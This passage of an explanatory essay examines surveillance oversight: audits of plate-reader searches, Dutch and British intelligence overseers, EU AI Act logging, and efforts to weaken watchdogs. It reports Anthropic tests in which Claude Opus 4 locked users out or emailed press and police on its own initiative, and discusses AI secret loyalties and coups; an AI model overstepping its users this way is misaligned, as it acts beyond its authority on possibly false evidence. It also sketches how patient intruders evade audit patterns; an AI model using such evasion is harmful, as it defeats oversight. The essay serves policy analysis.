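The same idea could also protect a real person. A woman who fears a particular officer could ask an independent office to put an alarm on her license plate, and the office would learn of each search as it happened. The Braselton chief's ex-girlfriend had no way to see such records at the time, and in August 2025 a judge refused her a restraining order for lack of evidence. The alarm should go to the office rather than to her, because otherwise any suspect could register a plate to find out whether the police were searching for it.

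### Someone who searches like everyone else

A patient intruder would avoid most of what exposed these officers. An intruder who ran one search a week from each of 20 stolen accounts could make 1,040 searches a year. If each search concerned a different plate, took place during the account owner's shift and gave the reason as "inv", the searches would show neither of the patterns that Audit Assistance is known to check. Random review would not help much either, because a reviewer who came across one of the searches would see what looked like an officer giving the department's usual reason.

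The cheapest defence may be to send officers a regular statement of the searches made from their accounts, as a bank does with payments, and ask them to report any they did not make. This would expose stolen accounts if officers read the statements, but not officers who willingly run searches for someone else. According to the Institute for Justice's database, a deputy in Hall County, Georgia, resigned after running ten unauthorised searches for a co-worker who had no access to the system.

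An analyst can also compare targets across accounts. Twenty searches from twenty accounts may look unrelated until someone notices that all twenty cars belong to bodyguards of the same minister. But to notice this, the analyst needs some idea of whom an intruder would want to follow, and has to gather information about those people to protect them.

The officers in The Washington Post's count were accused of misusing access they had through their jobs. The logs can't show whether spies have little use for American plate readers or use them in ways that these methods do not detect.

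### How good are the tools?

The ACLU wrote in August 2026 that nobody had independently evaluated Audit Assistance. Flock's evidence is that departments identified more misuse after the tool came out. The ACLU replied that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%. Arrests show only that it catches some of them, and the reviews in McDonough and Kalamazoo concern how often it flags legitimate searches, not how often it misses misuse.

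Older forms of auditing have had some outside scrutiny. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* examined the police department's quarterly audits of its plate-reader trial and found the reported figures generally accurate, with some data missing or late. This is reassuring about the record-keeping, but it doesn't show how much misuse an audit would catch.

A department could roughly estimate the share of misuse its tool catches by using cases it hears about in other ways. If victims and colleagues report 20 officers, and the tool had already flagged 12 of them, it is catching about 60% of the misuse that people report. The share for all misuse is probably lower, because the officers other people notice are likely to be the ones with the most conspicuous searches.

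An outside evaluator could get a better answer by planting searches. The evaluator could ask selected officers to run 50 staged searches that break the rules, for plates whose owners have agreed to it, without telling the supervisors who review the flags. If the tool flagged 45, its true detection rate for searches like these would probably lie between 78% and 97%. Some of the searches should imitate a patient intruder, because a test of nothing but midnight searches for one plate would measure only how well the tool catches people like the Braselton chief.

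## Who checks the people in charge, and who checks the checkers?

The police chief in Braselton ran the department that should have been checking his searches, so a subordinate who found them would have had to confront his boss. The problem is worse when the person who has captured the system is a minister or the head of an intelligence service, who can also tell the technical staff what to log and what to delete. Someone whom these people do not command has to run any safeguard against them.

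Britain and the Netherlands have two of the best-documented systems of outside oversight. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), headed by a senior judge, oversees about 600 public authorities, from the domestic security service MI5 to local councils. In the Netherlands, two small bodies oversee the AIVD and MIVD, the services that warned about Russian camera hacking. The TIB rules on surveillance before it starts, and the CTIVD supervises it during and after use.

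### Approval before use

If the AIVD wants to tap a phone or hack a computer, the responsible minister must approve it first. The request then goes to the TIB's three members, two with judicial experience and one technical expert. They check whether the surveillance is necessary, proportionate to its purpose, and aimed as narrowly as possible, and whether a milder method would work. If they find the minister's approval unlawful, the service may not go ahead.

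In 2025 the TIB assessed 4,615 requests and found 206 of them, or 4.5%, unlawful. Some were merely careless and left out information. The services revised about 70% of the rejected requests, for instance by narrowing them, and then got approval. That left 60 requests, or about one a week, that the TIB considered unlawful even after revision. Some of these targeted people or companies that nobody suspected of being a threat but that might have information about someone who was.

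Britain has a similar "double lock", under which a minister and a Judicial Commissioner must both approve the most intrusive warrants. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists roughly 7,200 requests that needed a commissioner's decision. Commissioners refused 13, or about 0.2%. They refused one of 3,059 requests to intercept communications.

The Dutch refusal rate is about 25 times higher, but this does not show that British commissioners are lenient. The British commissioners asked for clarification in another 93 cases and approved most of them after the applicant explained or revised the request. The TIB might have recorded some of these as unlawful. If all 93 counted as initial refusals, the British rate would be about 1.5%. A low rate can also mean that applicants have learned what the commissioners will accept. Measuring how good the reviewers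 are would require sending them requests with known defects, as an evaluator could do with staged plate searches.

An approval rule alone does not stop a captor who never intends to ask permission. But it gives subordinates a reason to refuse, because a technician told to start a tap can ask to see the approval. At Telecom Italia, no outside body had to approve the secret files, so junior staff had only their bosses' word that the work was legitimate.

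### Inspecting the live system

Inspectors can look for surveillance that nobody requested. According to CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), its staff have direct access to all relevant information and systems of the two intelligence services it oversees. The services' employees must answer their questions, under oath if necessary. Inspectors may enter any premises, but need the occupant's consent to enter a home.

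In 2026 the CTIVD reported serious weaknesses. In several cases, employees could open restricted bulk datasets without authorisation or after their authorisation had ended. These large collections of information are mostly about people the services are not investigating. The published findings do not suggest that a spy was involved, but a spy inside the service would have benefited from the same lax controls.

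Ministers accepted most of the recommendations in CTIVD report 84 wholly or partly, according to the Dutch government's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026). In answers to parliament, the government attributed many of the problems to poor data management and weak internal checks on who has or had access. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom argues in *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes* (2026) that the findings show why oversight must be binding.

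Under a temporary law of July 2024, the CTIVD can currently make binding decisions on only some matters, such as how long the services may keep using a bulk dataset and certain steps in hacking operations. On other matters, a minister can disagree and carry on. The CTIVD considers some of the services' cybersecurity partnerships with companies unlawful because no law properly covers them. It told the services this in December 2023 and the ministers in April 2024. The ministers disagreed, and the CTIVD took the matter to parliament in February 2025.

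British inspectors carried out 393 inspections in 2024, including 36 of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. One error they dealt with that year involved a covert MI5 camera that remained accessible after its authorisation ended. MI5 then reviewed its other cameras and found ten more cases in which a camera had kept taking pictures without valid authority or staff had been slow to cancel an authorisation. MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, also could not find a considerable number of memory sticks, laptops and other portable devices that might have held material classified up to top secret. Most of the devices were encrypted or needed a PIN.

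The ten extra camera cases are known because MI5 looked for them and reported them. IPCO says authorities themselves report most of the errors it hears about. The intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 in 2023, and much of the increase came from MI5's stricter auditing of the reasons staff give for examining bulk data. Most of those mistakes were typing errors. As with misuse of plate readers, the count rises when someone starts looking, so it could stay low at an agency whose director was hiding something.

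Even inspectors with direct access can be misled, because they see only what the system displays. The intruders in Athens altered the commands that technicians used to check the switches, and a director who controls the technical staff could have them do the same to deceive inspectors. Inspectors need their own technical experts and evidence from outside the agency, such as earlier roots of a tamper-evident log. IPCO has a panel of technologists who join some inspections. It has also begun inspecting some police records remotely, which saves travel. But an overseer's login is another account that an intruder could steal, and it may give access to the records of several agencies.

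### Telling people afterwards

Someone who learns that the state watched them can complain, and the complaint may reveal what an inspector missed. Five years after certain kinds of surveillance, Dutch law requires the responsible minister to consider whether the target can be told. DutchNews.nl's *Military security service fails to brief the people it spied on* (2024) reports that the military security service, MIVD, had unlawfully failed to carry out this duty for four years.

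In Britain, the commissioner must inform people of an authority's error if it caused them significant harm or prejudice and telling them is in the public interest. In 2024 he found no such error under any of the powers he oversees. In several of the nine cases he investigated as potentially serious, police trying to help someone in crisis had gone to the wrong address, and he decided that the people living there had not suffered enough harm to meet the threshold. The threshold avoids worrying people about minor errors such as typing mistakes, but it also means that the watched person usually has no chance to say whether the harm was significant.

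### Rules on logs, second opinions and breaches

The European Union's AI Act classes remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, as high-risk and requires two of the disputed safeguards for it. Article 12 requires the system to log when each use began and ended, which database it searched, the input that led to a match and who checked the result. Article 14 forbids the operator to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

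If two officers judge independently and each would wrongly accept one false match in ten, both would accept the same false match only once in a hundred. An officer who can see that a colleague has already accepted a match is less likely to reject it. The second check protects people from false matches, but it does nothing when someone who has captured the system suppresses a match. The minimum log may not reveal the suppression either, because it is only required to keep the inputs that produced a match. If someone has set the system to ignore one face, that face need not appear in the log.

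The exceptions are wide. National or EU law can drop the two-person rule for police, migration and border work if legislators consider the rule disproportionate. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which excludes much of what the Dutch services do. These two rules also do not cover ordinary plate readers, because number plates are not biometric data.

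The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Stricter rules on live facial recognition by police in public places have applied since February 2025. Police may use it only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. They need prior approval from a court or an independent authority, except in an emergency, when they must request approval within 24 hours.

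Duties to report breaches also have gaps. EU police forces normally have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority about a breach that puts people at risk. Since October 2024, British telephone and internet companies have had to tell the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) about certain breaches involving surveillance powers. But British intelligence agencies do not have to tell the data protection regulator about a serious breach if it also counts as an error under surveillance law. They report it to IPCO instead, which cannot enforce data protection law. IPCO has asked the government to consider closing this gap.

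American regulators have disagreed about who must secure wiretap equipment. Section 105 of CALEA, a federal wiretap law, requires a carrier to ensure that interception within its switching premises starts only with lawful authority and an employee's active involvement. In January 2025, after the Salt Typhoon hacks, the telecoms regulator, the FCC, ruled that this obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It also proposed requiring them to certify each year that they had a plan to do so.

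A new majority reversed the ruling in November 2025 by two votes to one. It argued that the FCC had stretched a rule about interception on a carrier's premises into a vague duty covering whole networks. Chairman Brendan Carr preferred to work with the carriers, which had promised to fix flaws faster, tighten access and share information about threats. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented because nobody can enforce a voluntary promise. The majority's narrow reading of section 105 is defensible, but it doesn't require carriers to secure the rest of their networks, from which intruders can reach the wiretap equipment, as they did at two companies in the Salt Typhoon campaign.

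### Removing, starving or ignoring the overseer

Officials can often weaken the bodies that oversee them. In January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. In September a judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general.

Also in January 2025, Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counter-terrorism programmes. That left one member on a five-seat board that needs three to take formal decisions. In May 2025 a judge found two of the removals unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. The administration argued that a president who answers for the executive branch must be able to remove its officials. If so, the board can report on the president's own agencies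 only as long as the president chooses not to remove its members.

An oversight body can also lose its quorum without anyone attacking it. When one member of the CTIVD's complaints division left in 2025, the division could not take decisions until the seat was filled.

The government can also influence IPCO less visibly, through its budget. The Home Secretary, whose department IPCO inspects, allocated IPCO £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before. Requests for communications data, such as records of who called whom, rose by 31.5% between 2020 and 2024. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

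Ministers can refuse to cooperate as well. In November 2023, British inspectors learned of documents that the Foreign Office had cited when applying for authority to act overseas in ways that would otherwise be unlawful, and asked to see them. The Foreign Secretary refused on 3 July 2024, the day before a general election, saying that the documents were outside the commissioner's remit. It was the first time any authority had denied the commissioner a document. He made a formal demand under his legal powers, and the new Foreign Secretary handed over the documents that September. A change of government had removed the minister who refused, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if a minister stayed in office and kept refusing.

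Sometimes an overseer finds that an agency has broken a rule, and the government then changes the rule. IPCO found that MI5 and GCHQ had disregarded an official code of practice, which told authorities not to use exemptions in data protection law to invite phone and internet companies to hand over communications data voluntarily. The new code of June 2025 omits this restriction. The change may have been sensible, since the commissioner had accepted that strict compliance would be unworkable. But it shows that an overseer who can enforce only existing rules has little protection against the people who write them.

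### Secrecy and who supplies the figures

Secrecy makes all these failures harder to see. The British prime minister decides, in consultation with IPCO, whether IPCO's annual report can be published in full. The prime minister received the report for 2024 in July 2025, and it was published that December. IPCO is now exempt from freedom of information requests.

Secrecy can also make searches harder to log. A newer British power lets intelligence agencies search datasets that other organisations hold. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) notes that auditing these searches may be technically impossible, or too risky because the log would show the other organisation whom the agency was interested in. Cryptographic commitments might reduce that risk if the data holder were willing to use them.

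Even within one agency, relevant facts may not reach the people who need them. After two people were arrested on suspicion of leaking secrets from the office of the Dutch counter-terrorism coordinator, the CTIVD found that one part of the AIVD had known about security flaws at that office, but the AIVD's security authority had not. Dividing information between departments limits what one traitor can take, but it can also prevent anyone from putting the warning signs together.

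The public mostly has to rely on the agencies' own totals. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (Bellon, Haller and colleagues, 2025) tests whether anyone checks these totals. A national security letter is a demand, usually from the FBI, for records such as a customer's phone or bank details. The FBI can send one without a judge's approval and often forbids the company to mention it. The Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence each publish yearly figures on the requests in these letters, so the two sets should agree.

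For two years they did not:

| Year | Justice Department total | Intelligence office total | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 64,006 | 63,466 | 63,466 |
| 2021 | 31,825 | 39,214 | 31,825 |

Someone had apparently swapped two digits in the 2019 figure, turning 19,061 requests for subscriber information into 19,601. The 2021 error was much larger, at 23%. Bellon and colleagues found no sign that anyone had publicly noticed either error before they reported both. The government then corrected the 2019 figure and promised to correct the 2021 one.

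Both mistakes overstated the extent of the surveillance, so they do not suggest a cover-up, but they do suggest that an agency could also publish a figure that was too low without anyone objecting, at least if it made the same mistake in both reports. Companies' own figures could not have exposed such a mistake, because American law lets companies publish only ranges, such as 0 to 499 letters, and many publish nothing. Between 2015 and 2020, companies released the text of only 0.3% of the letters issued.

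Officials told the researchers that the system for tracking the letters is not set up to count them and that resources are short. Publishing the figures in a spreadsheet, next to those for earlier years, would make errors easier to spot without revealing more secrets. Bellon and colleagues also wondered whether the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could assess how well this kind of reporting works, but the board had lost its quorum by the time their paper appeared in March 2025.

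### Who checks the checkers?

Overseers make mistakes too. Under the temporary Dutch law, a minister can appeal some of the TIB's decisions to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. In the first successful appeal, in May 2025, the court found that the TIB had misunderstood how far the approval reached and how the service would reduce the data it collected, so it annulled the decision and told the TIB to decide again.

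The appeal corrected an error, but the TIB now has to write out every element of its reasoning in case a minister appeals. This takes up much of the time of its 17 staff, and the TIB says some operations have had to wait longer as a result.

Overseers can also become too helpful. In 2025 the TIB expected to reject a request to extend a years-long operation, because the service had applied under the temporary law. It suggested that the service also apply under the ordinary law, then approved that request immediately. The TIB explains that interrupting the operation could have harmed national security. The suggestion may have been proper, since the second request met the legal test, but an outsider cannot tell from the published account whether the TIB was giving practical advice or doing the service a favour.

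The Netherlands plans to merge the TIB and CTIVD into one body with binding powers, under a revised law expected in the summer of 2028. The merged body could follow an operation from the initial request to the deletion of the data. But a hostile government would then have only one institution to capture, and inspectors would be checking operations that their own colleagues had approved.

### Making several people agree

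Another approach is to build the system so that no single person can misuse it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends this for AI much more capable than today's. It proposes that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, audit it for secret loyalties, and set rules that stop one person from directing too much of it.

Requiring several parties to agree protects some functions better than others. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance each year of compromising any one of three independent suppliers. If all three must approve a change to the watchlist, the chance of capturing all of them is 0.01³, or one in a million. But if each supplier also receives the complete video, the intruder needs only one of them to watch it, and the chance of that is:

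1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03

Dividing control in this way makes it much harder to direct or alter the system, but about three times easier to watch people through it. A city can reduce the risk of spying by giving each supplier only part of the data. It also has to make sure the suppliers are not reselling the same model.

The cost of outside approval depends on how many decisions need it. IPCO's budget, which also covers inspections, works out at roughly £50 for each of the about 300,000 applications and warrants it approved in 2024. At the same rate, outside approval of the 115,578 plate searches that Atlanta's police reviewed would cost almost £6 million. A city could more realistically require approval only for searches that follow one person for weeks, and check the rest afterwards.

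Approval can be fairly quick, although delay is a common objection. In a letter to parliament, TIB (2025) recalled the Dutch services' complaints that the 2017 surveillance law hampered them. The TIB deals with about 96% of requests within a week of the minister's decision, and IPCO aims to process the most urgent requests for communications data within six hours. In an emergency, a Dutch minister can approve surveillance orally and let it start at once. If the TIB later finds the surveillance unlawful, the service must destroy everything it collected.

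Officials sometimes use emergency procedures for requests that are not urgent. By April 2024, British authorities were marking a quarter of their requests to IPCO for communications data as urgent, more than double the share in 2019, and inspectors found that some were misusing the label. The share fell to 18% by November after IPCO intervened. Dutch services used their emergency procedure for only 2.9% of requests in 2025. The TIB found four of these uses unjustified but imposed no consequences.

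### Employees and machines that refuse

Many of the known abuses came to light because a colleague spoke up. In Britain, employees of the authorities IPCO oversees can report serious concerns to it. IPCO received three disclosures in 2024. It found one unsubstantiated, closed another for lack of information, and was still investigating the third when it published its report.

In the Netherlands, an intelligence service employee must normally report suspected wrongdoing to the service first, which is little use if its director is responsible. The complaints division of the CTIVD, the Dutch intelligence oversight body, received three reports about the MIVD, the military intelligence service, in 2025, one of which turned out to concern another organisation. The division had too few investigators and did not start preparing its investigations until late that year.

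The main objection to protected whistleblowing is that it invites leaks, and a false or careless report can expose a lawful operation. A confidential channel to cleared inspectors reduces this risk. It also gives a worried employee an alternative to calling a journalist, but only if the inspectors act on the reports they receive.

As AI takes over work that employees used to do, fewer people are in a position to object. Forethought therefore recommends that AI systems follow the law rather than simply obey whoever is in charge. It describes a military system trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear instruction about which comes first. In a crisis, it might carry out an illegal order. An AI surveillance agent with similarly unclear instructions might track a journalist because the police chief told it to.

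It is hard to make a model refuse improper searches because, like a login check, it often cannot detect why someone wants a search. Someone who has captured the system can lie about the reason or split a suspicious task into ordinary-looking searches. It is more reliable to have the software require a signed approval from an outside body and check the signature, because the model then doesn't have to judge anyone's motives.

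Letting a model report its users adds further risk. In tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the press and law enforcement when it encountered evidence of serious wrongdoing and had instructions to act boldly. Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. An intruder could plant false evidence to make the model leak a real investigation. Sending reports only to an inspectorate would limit the damage, but too many mistaken reports could overwhelm an office that already lacks investigators.

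Whoever controls the model can retrain it to stop refusing. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. It expects some safeguards, such as terms of service that a supplier enforces technically, to survive because no one person can remove them. Technical enforcement gives the supplier a veto over a government's surveillance, which is useful against a would-be dictator but is also a form of hidden control that a buyer should worry about.

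### Watching everyone to prevent catastrophe

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the case in which surveillance would be most needed. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from common materials. If even one person in a million wanted to use one, cities would be lost. Banning the materials would not work, and punishment would come too late.

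Bostrom argues that if a technology made mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups, civilisation could survive only by stopping nearly every attempt in advance. He sketches a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. He does not recommend building this now, but argues that extreme surveillance might be the lesser evil if such a technology can be invented.

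In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom sketches a surveillance system in which software blurs intimate images and can hide people's identities, while other software and human overseers watch the officers. He acknowledges that such a system could help a despot and make tyranny more durable. He proposes dividing control, so that the system works only when several independent parties consent and each decision-maker sees only the information they need. He thinks there may be no fundamental technical barrier to a system that is effective and still fairly resistant to misuse, though that doesn't mean one would be achieved in practice.

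The economist Bryan Caplan had set out a strong counter-argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Totalitarian governments have faced foreign rivals, and their citizens could see that people elsewhere lived better. A world government would have no rivals, and with good enough surveillance it might never fall. Caplan considered this a catastrophic risk in its own right. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Bostrom, objected in the magazine *Aeon* in 2021 to reasoning that can make measures like global surveillance seem justified by the enormous value of the far future.

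Bostrom can reply that refusing to build the system is also a gamble, and a losing one in his imagined world. The choice then depends on how likely such a technology is, how well surveillance would stop it, and how likely the wrong people are to take control of the system and keep it. Nobody has good estimates of any of these. The safeguards he relies on exist on a smaller scale in Britain and the Netherlands, but overseers there depend on courts, parliaments and a press that their governments do not fully control. A worldwide system would need equally independent institutions, but it would have far more power over the people who run them.

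Bostrom also discusses preparing such a system in advance and turning it on only if a black ball appears. He warns that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which is a risk even if nobody intends to use the system. For example, Vodafone Greece had never used the wiretapping function in its switches, but someone else turned it on.
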